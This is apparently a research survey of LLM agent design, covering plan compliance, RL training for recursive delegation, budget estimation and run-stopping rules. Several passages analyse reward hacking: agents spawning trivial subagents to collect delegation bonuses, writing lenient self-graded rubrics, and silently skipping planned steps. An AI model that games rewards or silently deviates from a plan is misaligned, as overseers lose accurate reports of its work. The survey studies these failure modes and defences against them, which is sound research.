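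A fairer measure would give agents credit for changing the plan openly. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives full marks to an agent that needs to replan and then follows the revised plan exactly. Some harnesses make these changes easy to see. Bui writes that an OpenDev agent that hits a dependency conflict or an unexpected test failure can call a planning subagent again for a new plan based on the current code. A user can then compare the two plans, which isn't possible when the agent silently skips a step.

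There is also some evidence on whether following a plan pays off. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models. The agents didn't write these plans themselves. The standard prompt told them to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch, and the researchers then removed, added or reordered steps. They scored compliance as

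$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3},$$

where *PPC* is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, *POC* is the share that first appeared in the right relative order, and *PPF* falls below 1 if the agent adds phases outside the plan. For example, an agent that does all four phases but tries to reproduce the bug before reading the code scores 1, 0.75 and 1, for a total of 0.91. One that reads the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a total of 0.63.

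Agents followed the plan more closely in runs that solved the issue. This alone is weak evidence that following the plan helps, because easy issues are easier both to solve and to handle in the standard order. The experiments with altered prompts give stronger evidence. Agents solved fewer issues without the standard plan, and removing a phase from it hurt performance even when agents usually skipped that phase. Repeating the plan every five steps made agents follow it more closely and solve more issues.

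But agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, and adding reasonable-sounding phases, such as running the existing tests at the start, could also lower success. This is a strong argument against strict enforcement, since agents would have to follow bad plans too. The Claude Code team similarly saw that frequent reminders made better models stick to a list they should have changed.

An agent has the most reason to stick to a plan when other people or agents rely on it. If a user approved a migration plan because it included a backup, the agent shouldn't drop the backup on its own judgement, even if it is probably right that nothing will go wrong. If nobody else depends on a step, the agent can reasonably change it as long as it updates the written plan.

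### Evidence from stronger models

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Oota and colleagues tested the strongest closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Liu and colleagues included GPT-5 mini, a small closed model. That model often skipped reproducing the bug and adapted its approach to the difficulty of the issue, but it did better with the standard plan than without one.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) comes closer. It covers long coding jobs in which the agent has to keep extending its own work, and compares a prompt to solve the problem with a prompt to plan first. With GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, planning first had no consistent effect, raising some scores slightly and lowering others. However, a single instruction to plan at the start is different from a stored list that the harness keeps showing to the model.

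*TokenEconomizer* (2026) hid Claude Code's task-list tools from Claude Sonnet 5, but it hid 15 other tools at the same time, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the list. No public experiment covered here directly tests Anthropic's decision to stop supplying those tools to its newest models by default. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that strong models would solve about as many tasks without the list, but that their runs could be longer and more expensive.

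## Training models to delegate

In the experiments so far, models split tasks because a prompt or a program required it. Reinforcement learning can instead train a model to delegate. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely. For a recursive agent, those choices include when to split a task, what to hand to each subagent and how to combine the results.

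The difficulty is working out which choices deserve credit, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose a main agent gives the accounts, orders and search parts of the database migration to three subagents, and only the search part fails. If every agent receives the score for the whole job, training discourages the good work on accounts and orders along with the bad work on search. When a job succeeds, the same rule rewards even a subagent that did nothing useful.

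### One model as parent and child

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (RAO) trains one model to act as every agent in the tree. The model acts by writing Python, much as in recursive language models, and can call `launch_subagent` to start a new copy of itself on a subtask. The copy can return any Python object, such as a number or a list, which the parent can use in later code. The parent can run subagents one after another or several at once. The harness limits the depth of the tree and the number of steps each agent can take.

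Every agent in the tree receives its own reward. For an agent with task $X$, whose direct subtasks form the set $C(X)$, the reward is

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c),$$

where $s$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well an agent did its task, and $\lambda$ sets the size of a delegation bonus. An agent with no subagents gets no bonus. At $\lambda$ = 0.4, an agent that completes its own task while three of its four subagents succeed receives 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. A program can check each subtask in a crafting game, but in the less tidy domains the researchers had GPT-5-mini judge the subagents' work.

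The training objective averages these rewards within each level of the tree and then across levels:

$$J = \frac{\bar{R}_0 + \bar{R}_1 + \dots + \bar{R}_D}{D+1}.$$

Here $\bar{R}_d$ is the expected reward of an agent at level $d$, and $D$ is the deepest level. Level 0 contains the original tasks. The model creates the tasks at all deeper levels, so its training tasks change as it learns. Subtasks are often simpler than the original task, so the model can succeed at some of them, and learn from that, before it can complete the whole task.

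To decide what counts as better than average, the researchers run the model eight times on each original task. They take each agent's reward and subtract the average reward of the main agents in the other seven runs. If that average is 0.4 and there is no delegation bonus, a subagent that succeeds gets +0.6 and one that fails gets −0.4, even if both worked in the same run. The comparison is rough because a subtask may be much easier than the original task. But the model invents different subtasks in each run, so there are no matching subtasks from other runs to compare them with.

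Subagents can also vastly outnumber main agents, so RAO gives each level the same total weight. With one main agent and nine subagents, the main agent gets a weight of 5 and each subagent gets 5/9.

Both features improved results in a test on crafting tasks. After 100 training steps, the full method solved 89% of tasks. It solved 79% when each subagent received the main agent's reward instead of its own, 75% without the weighting, and 61% with neither feature.

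### Gains on longer problems

The researchers compared RAO with single agents they had also trained by reinforcement learning. TextCraft-Synth is a version of the TextCraft game with invented items and deeper recipes. Oolong-Real contains questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. DeepDive has questions that require a chain of web searches. Scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Recursive agent |
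|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, 4–6 levels of crafting | 87 | 98 |
| TextCraft-Synth, 7–9 levels | 20 | 88 |
| Oolong-Real, about 55,000 tokens | 35.1 | 45.4 |
| Oolong-Real, about 175,000 tokens | 12.9 | 24.9 |
| DeepDive | 24 | 40 |

Training used only recipes with four to six levels on TextCraft-Synth and only inputs up to about 60,000 tokens on Oolong-Real. The recursive agent's large lead therefore extended to problems well beyond those it trained on. The DeepDive result is less certain because the test had only 50 questions and the difference was eight.

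Extra attempts don't explain the crafting result. When the single agent had 25 tries at each of the hardest recipes, it solved 48% of them at least once and used about twice as many steps as the recursive agent. On Oolong-Real, its best of 25 attempts averaged 29.1, below the recursive agent's 32.0, even assuming a perfect way to pick the best attempt.

How long the recursive agent took depended on whether its subtasks could run in parallel. In TextCraft-Synth, 84% of subagent calls ran at the same time as others, and the recursive agent finished the hardest recipes in 73 seconds on average, compared with 180 for the single agent. In DeepDive, each search usually depended on the one before, and only 1.6% of calls ran in parallel. On questions both agents answered correctly, the recursive agent took 233 seconds and the single agent took 13.

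On easy tasks, such as finding one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first but ended up no better than the single agent.

### Splitting better or solving better

These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better task splitting. The parent and its subagents share the same weights, so every training step changes both. A direct test would pair a trained parent with untrained subagents, then an untrained parent with trained subagents.

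In TextCraft-Synth, the agent had a lot of help splitting goals into tasks. Its prompt strongly recommended delegating intermediate ingredients, and a tool returned each item's recipe and number of crafting levels. The description of `launch_subagent` suggested how many steps to allow per level. The trained agent built deeper delegation trees for harder recipes, but it could largely follow the recipe to do so.

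Oolong-Real gives better evidence of learning to split. Between about steps 40 and 80 of training, the agent started printing the whole transcript into the main agent's context and filled it. It then went back to cutting the transcript into chunks and giving them to subagents. Nearly all its successful runs used a single layer of subagents, which suits this kind of reading.

RAO guards against gaming mainly by giving an agent little or no reward simply for delegating. In the main TextCraft-Synth and DeepDive runs, $\lambda$ was zero, so a parent's reward depended only on its own task. Training on Oolong-Real used the bonus, but based it on the share of subagents that succeeded. When the researchers instead rewarded the number of successes, the model launched more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed after step 40. With the share-based bonus, training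 stayed stable for all 50 steps of the test.

An agent could still collect the full share-based bonus by launching one trivial subagent. At $\lambda$ = 0.4, the bonus would never be worth more than completing the task, but an agent that expects to fail would still gain by collecting it.

### Choosing the right subtasks

A delegation bonus also rewards subtasks that succeed without being useful. In the migration, every subagent could do its part perfectly while none was assigned to update the nightly report script. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that RAO rewards solved subtasks, though solving a subtask doesn't show that it was the right one to create. Their method, SERA, trains one model to split, solve and evaluate tasks, with a separate reward for each skill.

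Before a subagent starts, the parent writes a rubric for its subtask, which is a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. For "Convert the order queries", the parent might give a weight of 0.7 to returning the same rows as the old database and 0.3 to removing the old syntax. When the subagent finishes, the same model scores its work against the rubric. Scores of 0.9 and 1 would give a total of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93. A subagent that doesn't complete the task gets zero. The total becomes the subagent's reward, while the main agent's reward still comes from a check of the final result.

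For splitting, SERA counts leaves, meaning agents with no subagents of their own. The reward for a delegation is

$$\text{result of the whole task} \times \frac{\text{leaves below this delegation}}{\text{leaves in the whole tree}}.$$

Suppose the accounts subagent starts three subagents, while the orders subagent works alone. The tree then has four leaves, three of them under the accounts subagent. If the migration succeeds, delegating the accounts task earns 0.75 and delegating the orders task earns 0.25. If it fails, both earn nothing.

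Lyu and colleagues tested the parts of SERA by adding them one at a time. TextWorld-Sync is a text game in which several agents share one world, with dependent tasks and conflicts over resources. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Training | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| None, but with subagents available | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| RAO | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| Rewards from untrained rubrics | 72.3 | 51.1 |
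| Rewards from trained rubrics | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Trained rubrics and the splitting reward | 74.3 | 65.1 |

The splitting reward added 4.8 points on TextWorld-Sync and nothing on TextCraft-Synth. Lyu and colleagues argue that the reward helps when subtasks depend on one another and adds little when they are shallow and nearly independent. This is plausible, because a recipe in TextCraft-Synth already lists its parts, whereas a poor split in TextWorld-Sync's shared world can leave agents waiting for or blocking one another.

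The effect of the splitting reward also seems to depend on task difficulty. On TextWorld-Sync, the reward raised success on the hardest tasks from 5.4% to 22.9% but lowered it on medium ones from 92.6% to 85.0%. On TextCraft-Synth's hardest recipes, which are not shallow, success fell from 11.5% to 6.1%. The overall gain of 4.8 points is uncertain because the full method's results had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across three random seeds. That variation does not easily explain the much larger gain on the hardest TextWorld-Sync tasks.

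Most of SERA's improvement probably came from solving subtasks better. Training the rubrics added 9.2 points on TextWorld-Sync, about twice as much as the splitting reward. The splitting reward had essentially no effect when the researchers added only that reward to RAO. Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge work makes the model better at doing it. But when they trained the model to write rubrics without using them as rewards, success on TextWorld-Sync fell to 45.6%, below RAO, which suggests that better rewards matter more than practice at judging.

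### Gaming a self-written test

Since the same model writes the rubric, does the work and marks it, it could learn to set easy criteria. SERA trains rubric-writing against outside checks to prevent this. The harness copies the environment at the moment of delegation and runs the subtask several times, and a program or an outside model marks each attempt as a success or failure. For each pair of a success and a failure, the rubric's penalty is

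$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_{\text{success}} + s_{\text{failure}}),$$

where $\delta$ is the margin by which the success should score higher. A rubric that gives every attempt full marks has a penalty of $\delta$ on every pair, so generosity doesn't pay. Rubrics also have to separate good work from bad, not just produce varied scores. When the researchers added a reward for spreading the scores out, success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8% to 65.8%.

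This also reduces the need for outside judging. On TextWorld-Sync, SERA called the outside judge about 36,000 times during training, compared with 148,000 for RAO. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still become too lenient when it applies a rubric. This couldn't have inflated the reported success rates, though, because a program checked the final results.

The splitting reward has a clearer loophole. Lyu and colleagues write that trivial hand-offs score near zero, but this is true only if the tree has many other leaves. If the main agent does nearly everything itself and launches one subagent to rename a file, that subagent is the only leaf, and the delegation earns the maximum reward as long as the migration succeeds. Rewarding only successful jobs limits the harm, as does using the splitting reward for only two of every twenty training updates.

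Both benchmarks are synthetic, and the only model tested had 4 billion parameters.

### Kimi's agent swarm

Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, trained a much larger system for searching the web and handling many documents. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), training changes only the main agent, or orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their output like any other tool result. Because only the orchestrator is learning, training doesn't have to divide credit for the result between it and the subagents.

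The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the final result. The other two address opposite failures. An orchestrator can learn to do everything itself without testing whether delegation would help, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for starting subagents. With that reward alone, it could start many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that subagents complete. During training, Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, which leaves only the final result to optimise.

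Moonshot also limits critical steps, meaning the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 31 critical steps. Dividing the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps would reduce the total to 19. The training tasks were too large for one agent to finish easily within its limits, so splitting them helped even without an explicit instruction to do so.

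On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web research questions, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. A single agent whose harness discarded old history scored 74.9%, which narrowed the gap to 3.5 points. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, and the swarm reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times faster. On Moonshot's own benchmark, the swarm scored 58.3% and the single agent 41.6%, but Moonshot designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

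Keeping the subagents fixed during training makes it easier to tell what the orchestrator learned. If results improve, the orchestrator must be splitting, directing or combining the work better, or successfully doing more of it itself. *Kimi K2.5* reports that accuracy and parallelism rose together during training. Its benchmark comparisons between the swarm and a single agent are weaker evidence that the orchestrator learned to split work, because the swarm also has more contexts and more computation.

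An orchestrator could game both temporary rewards by creating subtasks that are easy to finish and contribute nothing, and it might keep doing this to some extent after the rewards reach zero. The limit on critical steps wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a useless subagent adds no critical steps if it finishes before the slowest useful one.

Moonshot has continued with this approach. Kimi's page for K2.5 lists a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, and Kimi's help page *Agent Swarm*, which offers the swarm with the newer K3 model, lists 300 and 4,000. A swarm that large could waste a lot of computation on useless subagents without making the user wait longer.

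## Measurements of how agents budget effort

An orchestrator with 300 subagents can still run out of tokens before it reaches the important part of a job. To work within a budget, an agent has to estimate how many tokens the remaining work will need, divide its tokens among its tasks, and give up on a task that won't succeed. These abilities are separate, so in the database migration an agent might correctly predict that converting the queries will take 200,000 tokens and then waste half of them on the settings file. Or it might divide its tokens sensibly but keep retrying a date calculation that it will never get right.

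### Estimating the remaining cost

In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked a model at each turn of a task whether it could still finish within the budget and, if so, how much more it would need. The model answered with an interval, such as 800 to 1,200 tokens, or with "impossible".

A model could always be right by giving a huge interval, so the scoring penalises width. If the true remaining cost is $R$ and the interval runs from $L$ to $H$, the score is

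$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{H-L}{R}\right)$$

when the interval contains $R$, and zero when it doesn't. With a true cost of 1,000 tokens, an interval of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, while 500 to 1,500 scores nothing.

Asking for estimates during a run would use tokens, so the researchers recorded complete runs first. They replayed each one to the same model, stopping after every turn except the last to ask for an estimate. The model saw only the record up to that point and a summary of its usage so far. The researchers compared its estimate with what the rest of the run had actually used. This test is slightly harsh, since a second run from the same point might have used more or less, and even an ideal estimator would sometimes miss.

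There were four environments:

| Environment | Task | Budget | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets in a small grid | 2,500 tokens | 128 |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that require several searches | 3,500 tokens | 128 |
| SWE-bench | Fix issues in open-source projects | Tokens, based on the median run, and at most 160 turns | 64 |
| Warehouse | Manage stock and cash for an electronics firm | Money, weeks and storage space | 128 |

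Warehouse uses sales data from a real distributor. It has no natural point of success, because more cash is always better. The researchers therefore set a cash target and three limits for each run after it finished, so that half the runs met them and half didn't.

The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. All ran with reasoning off or set low, and with at most 800 tokens per reply. Their estimates might improve with more reasoning.

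### Ability and optimism

The model that completed the most tasks was often not the best at estimating their cost. On SWE-bench, Opus fixed 71.9% of issues, and its estimated intervals contained the true cost 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 fixed 57.8%, but its intervals contained the true cost 44.3% of the time.

Lin and colleagues put the correlation between task success and budget awareness at about 0.35 and call it weak. In some places they apply this figure to the accuracy of the intervals, and in others to the judgement of whether the task was still possible. Recalculating from their published results gives about 0.44 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Only 15 combinations of model and environment have a success rate, so the 95% confidence interval for either correlation runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.8. Stronger agents may well be better estimators overall, but the results show that being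 good at a task doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the budget it needs.

The evidence that models are optimistic is firmer. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, as people tend to do with their own work. Weaker models were generally more optimistic. In runs that eventually failed, models still rated the task as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They did not commonly warn of failure until the last fifth of the run.

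Seeing more of a run did not reliably help models judge whether a task was possible. Gemini's average score over all turns was 21.9 points higher than its first-turn score on Sokoban, while Qwen's was 12.5 points lower on SWE-bench.

A harness could make some of these estimates without the model. For example, if the first four turns cost $200,000, it can predict another $50,000 for each remaining turn. On Warehouse, the models mostly predicted storage use better than this rule did, especially early on, but the rule was often just as good at predicting spending.

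Training raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 25.5% to about 90% at judging whether a Sokoban puzzle could still be solved. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the untrained model probably had trouble with the answer format as well as the question. Estimating intervals was harder, and the share containing the true value rose from 10.5% to 47%. Models trained on one task kept only 17–36% of their reward when tested on another.

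### Stopping runs that will fail

Lin and colleagues then calculated the effect of having the harness end each run at the first "impossible". Doing this would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, or about 7 to 19 of each model's 448 runs.

These averages combine very different environments. The table gives savings as a range across models, from lowest to highest. A false alarm is an answer of "impossible" at one turn of a run that later succeeded.

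| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs (%) | False alarms, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19 | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11–48 | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51 | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42–91 | 545 |

The published false-alarm rates, 2.2–6.6%, are apparently too low because their denominators include failed runs. The rates are supposed to cover only successful runs, but Qwen's Sokoban rate is based on 1,038 estimates, far too many to come from the nine puzzles it solved.

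Outside Warehouse, the 17 false alarms could have cut off at most 17 of more than 800 successful runs. That limit may be too low for SWE-bench, because the researchers sampled 512 turns per model, and an agent that checked itself after every turn would have more chances to raise a false alarm. Each Warehouse run had ten estimates, so Qwen's 189 false alarms there must have affected at least 19 of the 64 runs that met their targets. Opus's 50 false alarms must have affected at least five successful runs.

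Most of the harm and the largest savings therefore come from the environment with artificial targets. On SWE-bench, which is the better guide for coding agents, early stopping appears to do little harm and to be moderately useful. Opus would have stopped 7 of its 18 failed runs and saved 29% of their tokens. The calculation leaves out the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every turn, which would reduce the savings.

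Whether to stop also depends on what success is worth. If the chance of success is $q$, a finished job is worth $v$ and the remaining work costs $c$, the agent should continue as long as $qv > c$. Suppose the migration is worth $500 and finishing the attempt would cost $5. The agent should keep going unless its chance of success is below 1%. A warning that is right nine times out of ten wouldn't be a good enough reason to stop, because it would still leave a 10% chance of success.

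### Dividing a budget among possible tools

Testing how well agents divide a budget is harder, because it requires knowing the best division. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) uses a problem for which the best division can be determined. An agent receives 60 tasks from eight families, one at a time, and can create only three reusable tools. Each tool handles every later task from its family. Three families are common, with about 17 tasks each, and five are rare, with about two each.

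A tool for a rare family wastes a slot that could have earned about 17 points, while waiting to see whether a family comes up again costs only one point. The best approach is to pass on a family the first time and build when it returns. The researchers presented the same 24 sequences in four ways:

- In the abstract version, the tasks are coloured balls and the model chooses whether to keep a colour.
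- In the second version, the tasks are real number problems, but the model still only says keep or pass.
- In the third, the model has to write code for any family it keeps, though the code doesn't have to work.
- In the full version, the model writes scripts, and the harness tests them and runs them again on later tasks.

This table shows what percentage of the slots the models used were on a family they had not seen before.

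| Model | Coloured balls | Number problems | Code required | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 33 | 99 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 92 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 29 | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 0 | 39 | 100 |

The models could reason about the trade-off. In the task with coloured balls, Opus wrote that it was still gathering information and that it was too early to commit. But when it had to write scripts, it started on the first problem immediately and mentioned the limit only when it had almost reached it.

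Wang and Xu kept only sequences with a rare family among the first three tasks, which is somewhat unfair to eager agents and exaggerates how harmful eagerness is. This selection can't explain the difference between the columns, though, because every version used the same sequences.

Reinforcement learning on an abstract problem about coloured balls cut Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's first-sight choices from 74% to 6%. The improvement carried over to coins in a treasure chest and arrows in a quiver, but not to the practical task of writing scripts. An agent that answers sensibly when asked how to divide its effort may therefore still spend that effort on whatever task is in front of it.

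### Paying for each call

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined a smaller choice, whether to use a tool (a web search or a calculator) for a single question. The researchers ran each model without the tool, with the tool on every question, and with a free choice. They could then work out which calls had helped.

On 500 questions about people and things from real chat logs, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it chose for itself. Picking the better of the answers with and without search for each question would have scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 chose to search on 32% of questions, close to the 39% in this ideal selection, so its main problem was searching on the wrong questions. The 0.94 slightly overstates the benefit of choosing well, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and taking the better of two raises the score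 even when searching makes no difference.

The researchers also told six open models the price of a search and how much remained of an imaginary $10,000 budget. At $25 per search, for example, the budget covered 400 searches. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within budget, while Llama 3.2 and Mistral Small hardly responded to the price. When the prompt only implied the limit, none of the six kept its searches under control. The harness therefore still needs to enforce a hard limit, even when the model is told the price of a call.

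Wu and colleagues got better results from a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether it needs help with a question. When searches were limited to 40% of the questions, the classifier raised the scores of five of the six models by 0.02 to 0.05 and left the sixth unchanged. But it ranked all 500 questions before using any searches, whereas the harness kept each model's first 200 searches. Some of the gain must therefore come from seeing all the questions in advance. An agent with a written task list can likewise compare its tasks before starting the first.

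### A search that narrows as the budget runs down

Software can also decide where the next part of the budget goes. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, the Budget-Aware Value Tree, for questions that take several Wikipedia searches to answer. The method keeps several partial lines of research and repeatedly chooses one to extend.

The state of each line consists of the question, the model's reasoning, its searches and their results. The software also tracks how many tool calls and output tokens are left. It subtracts one call for each successful tool call, and after each step it subtracts the number of tokens the model wrote.

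After every step, the same model acts as a critic and estimates how much that step added. The software adds this change to the score of the line so far. Li and colleagues ask for the change because models tend to overrate their work when they score it as a whole. The new score determines what happens next on that line:

- If it reaches a set threshold, the model writes an answer.
- If it rose but is still below the threshold, the model continues in the same direction.
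- If it stayed the same or fell, the model tries a different search or idea.

The software chooses which line to extend at random, with better lines more likely. Let $r$ be the share of the budget that remains, using whichever of tool calls and tokens is closer to running out. The probability of choosing line $i$, with score $V_i$, is

$$P(i) = \frac{V_i^{1/r}}{\sum_j V_j^{1/r}}.$$

Suppose there are two lines, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4:

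| Budget left | Exponent $1/r$ | Chance of extending the better line |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
| 25% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% |

The search therefore explores widely at first and then concentrates on its best line. If the budget is nearly gone before any line has produced an answer, the software makes the model answer from the most promising one.

The comparison method ran independent attempts until the budget ran out and took the most common answer. With five tool calls, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 19.4% exactly right answers across four sets of questions using this method and 33.8% using the tree method. With 20 calls, the comparison method reached only 33.4%. With Qwen3-30B, the tree method scored 38.6% with five calls, while the comparison method scored 29.3% with 20.

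Li and colleagues also added the parts one at a time, using GPT-OSS-20B and ten calls:

| Method | Exactly right (%) |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 26.8 |
| Tree, choosing lines at random | 21.5 |
| Tree with the critic's scores | 30.9 |
| Tree with scores and the budget rule | 38.8 |

Branching alone worsened results because it spread a small budget over too many branches. Adding the budget rule to a search that already had good scores to guide it gained 7.9 points, which is fairly direct evidence that changing strategy as the budget shrinks helps.

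The budget counts only output tokens, so it leaves out the tokens the model re-reads from each line's history. The paper also contains a proof that, with enough budget, the search will very probably reach an answer. The proof assumes that some line makes steady progress by the critic's scores, and it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Like search mode in Oota and colleagues' experiments, the method needs to be able to return to earlier states, which is easy on Wikipedia but not in a live database.

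*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this tree by adding a choice between kinds of action. At each step, the software can search, split the question into parts or answer. It scores each action by estimating its value, subtracting a penalty that grows as the budget tightens, and dividing the result by the amount of budget the action is expected to use. Splitting a question is therefore weighed against simply looking something up. Fang and colleagues report overall gains over four other methods, mostly from the budget penalty, though the gains varied with the questions and the model.

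### Training with budget rewards

Budgeting can also be part of a model's training. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on AppWorld. At every turn, the prompt included the total budget and the amount left. The researchers compared eleven training objectives, and three simple ones show how much the details matter:

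| Objective | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 1 | 0 | 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| No reward for overspending | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for overspending | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose an agent that continues will finish within budget with probability $p$ and otherwise overspend. Under the second objective, continuing earns $p$ on average and quitting earns nothing, so the agent never gains by quitting. Under the third, continuing earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so the agent does better to quit when $p$ is below one half. Consistent with this, the fixed penalty generally did best at keeping agents within budget, but a penalty that grew smoothly with the overspend more often gave the highest rate of success within a given budget.

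Lamb and colleagues found that the gains from training extended to unseen budgets of the same kind. With limits on the number of steps, the gains also extended to a different set of AppWorld tasks and, without retraining, to another benchmark called ASTRA.

But the researchers trained a separate model for each environment and each kind of resource, so the results don't show that a model trained to save steps would also save tokens. Together with Wang and Xu's experiment, these results suggest that agents can learn to adjust to a different amount of a resource more easily than to a different kind of decision.

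### Rules and settings in practice

Developers often don't leave the judgement to the agent. In its June 2025 account of how it built its multi-agent research system, Anthropic explained that its agents struggled to match their effort to the question, and that early versions could start 50 subagents for a simple query. The team therefore put rules in the main agent's prompt:

| Query | Agents | Tool calls |
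|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | Divided by responsibility |

A comparison can therefore take 20 to 60 calls, several times as many as a simple question. Under these rules, the model judges what type of query it has, which is easier than estimating how much work the query needs. The rules work only if the model classifies the query correctly and follows them. They suit research questions better than a database migration, whose difficulty may become clear only after the agent has read the code.

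Model providers also offer effort settings. The experiments in *BAGEN* used OpenAI's `reasoning_effort`, which can be set to "none", and Anthropic's `output_config.effort`, set to "low". Providers can train models to respond to such settings. According to Lamb and colleagues, Moonshot trained a separate version of Kimi K3 for each of several effort levels, using rewards with a sharp cut-off, and then combined the versions into one model.

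An effort setting affects how much work a model tends to do, but it doesn't cap the cost of a run. A developer running the migration overnight would probably want a higher effort level for the date calculations and a separate spending limit, in case the agent overestimates its chances of finishing them.

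## How runs end: surveys of agent code and tests of stopping

A spending limit will end the overnight migration when the money runs out, whether or not the agent has converted the date calculations. Ideally the agent stops earlier because the model has produced a completion signal.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed what counts as a completion signal in 17 widely used agent frameworks, which are libraries that supply the loop so that developers don't have to write their own. Sorting their records by type gives this table:

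| What normally ends a run | Frameworks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A turn without a tool call | 6 | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK |
| A call to a dedicated completion tool | 3 | `final_answer` in smolagents |
| A set phrase in the model's text | 2 | `CAMEL_TASK_DONE` in CAMEL |
| Model output of an undocumented kind | 2 | MetaGPT |
| The framework's own code or a counter | 3 | A stop event in LlamaIndex Workflows |
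| Unclear from the documentation | 1 | CrewAI |

In 13 of the 17 frameworks, the decision to stop therefore depends on something the model wrote. Wang and colleagues picked the frameworks by hand, so the count shows that the practice is common but can't be used to estimate the share of all agents that use it. Many frameworks also combine stopping rules. Vercel's AI SDK, for example, stops after a turn without a tool call or, by default, after 20 steps.

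A turn without a tool call is the easiest stop signal to use because the model needs no extra instructions, but it is ambiguous. If the agent writes "The tables are ready, and I'll convert the queries next" without calling a tool in the same turn, the harness ends the run even though a task remains. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, gives such a run the status `FINISHED`, which its code defines as having completed the current task. A different part of the program assigns a separate `STUCK` status. Counting `FINISHED` runs as successes would overestimate how often the agent succeeds.

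A dedicated tool or phrase is a clearer stop signal, but it fails if the model omits it. Wang and colleagues compared two set-ups with eight models on 12 scenarios. In one, the model had to report its stage in a marker at the end of its messages, and the harness used the marker to decide when to stop. In the other, a turn without a tool call ended the agent's work. The task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with the marker. Only 1.6% of the marker runs ended because the model claimed completion too early, while 22.7% ended because the marker was missing. In the other set-up, 45.5% of runs stalled when the model wrote a message instead of acting. Only one of the two prompts included the reporting instructions, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole 13-point difference.

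### What a hard bound can do

A hard limit ends a run even when the model is stuck in a loop or keeps adding tasks faster than it finishes them. OpenHands allows 500 rounds per run, while Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft framework, defaults to five.

The developer sets the round limit before the run, so reaching it doesn't show whether the work is finished. An agent that stops at round 500 may have finished the migration at round 300 and spent the rest tidying up, or it may have copied only half the orders. Raising the limit reduces the risk of cutting off a long job but lets a stuck one run longer.

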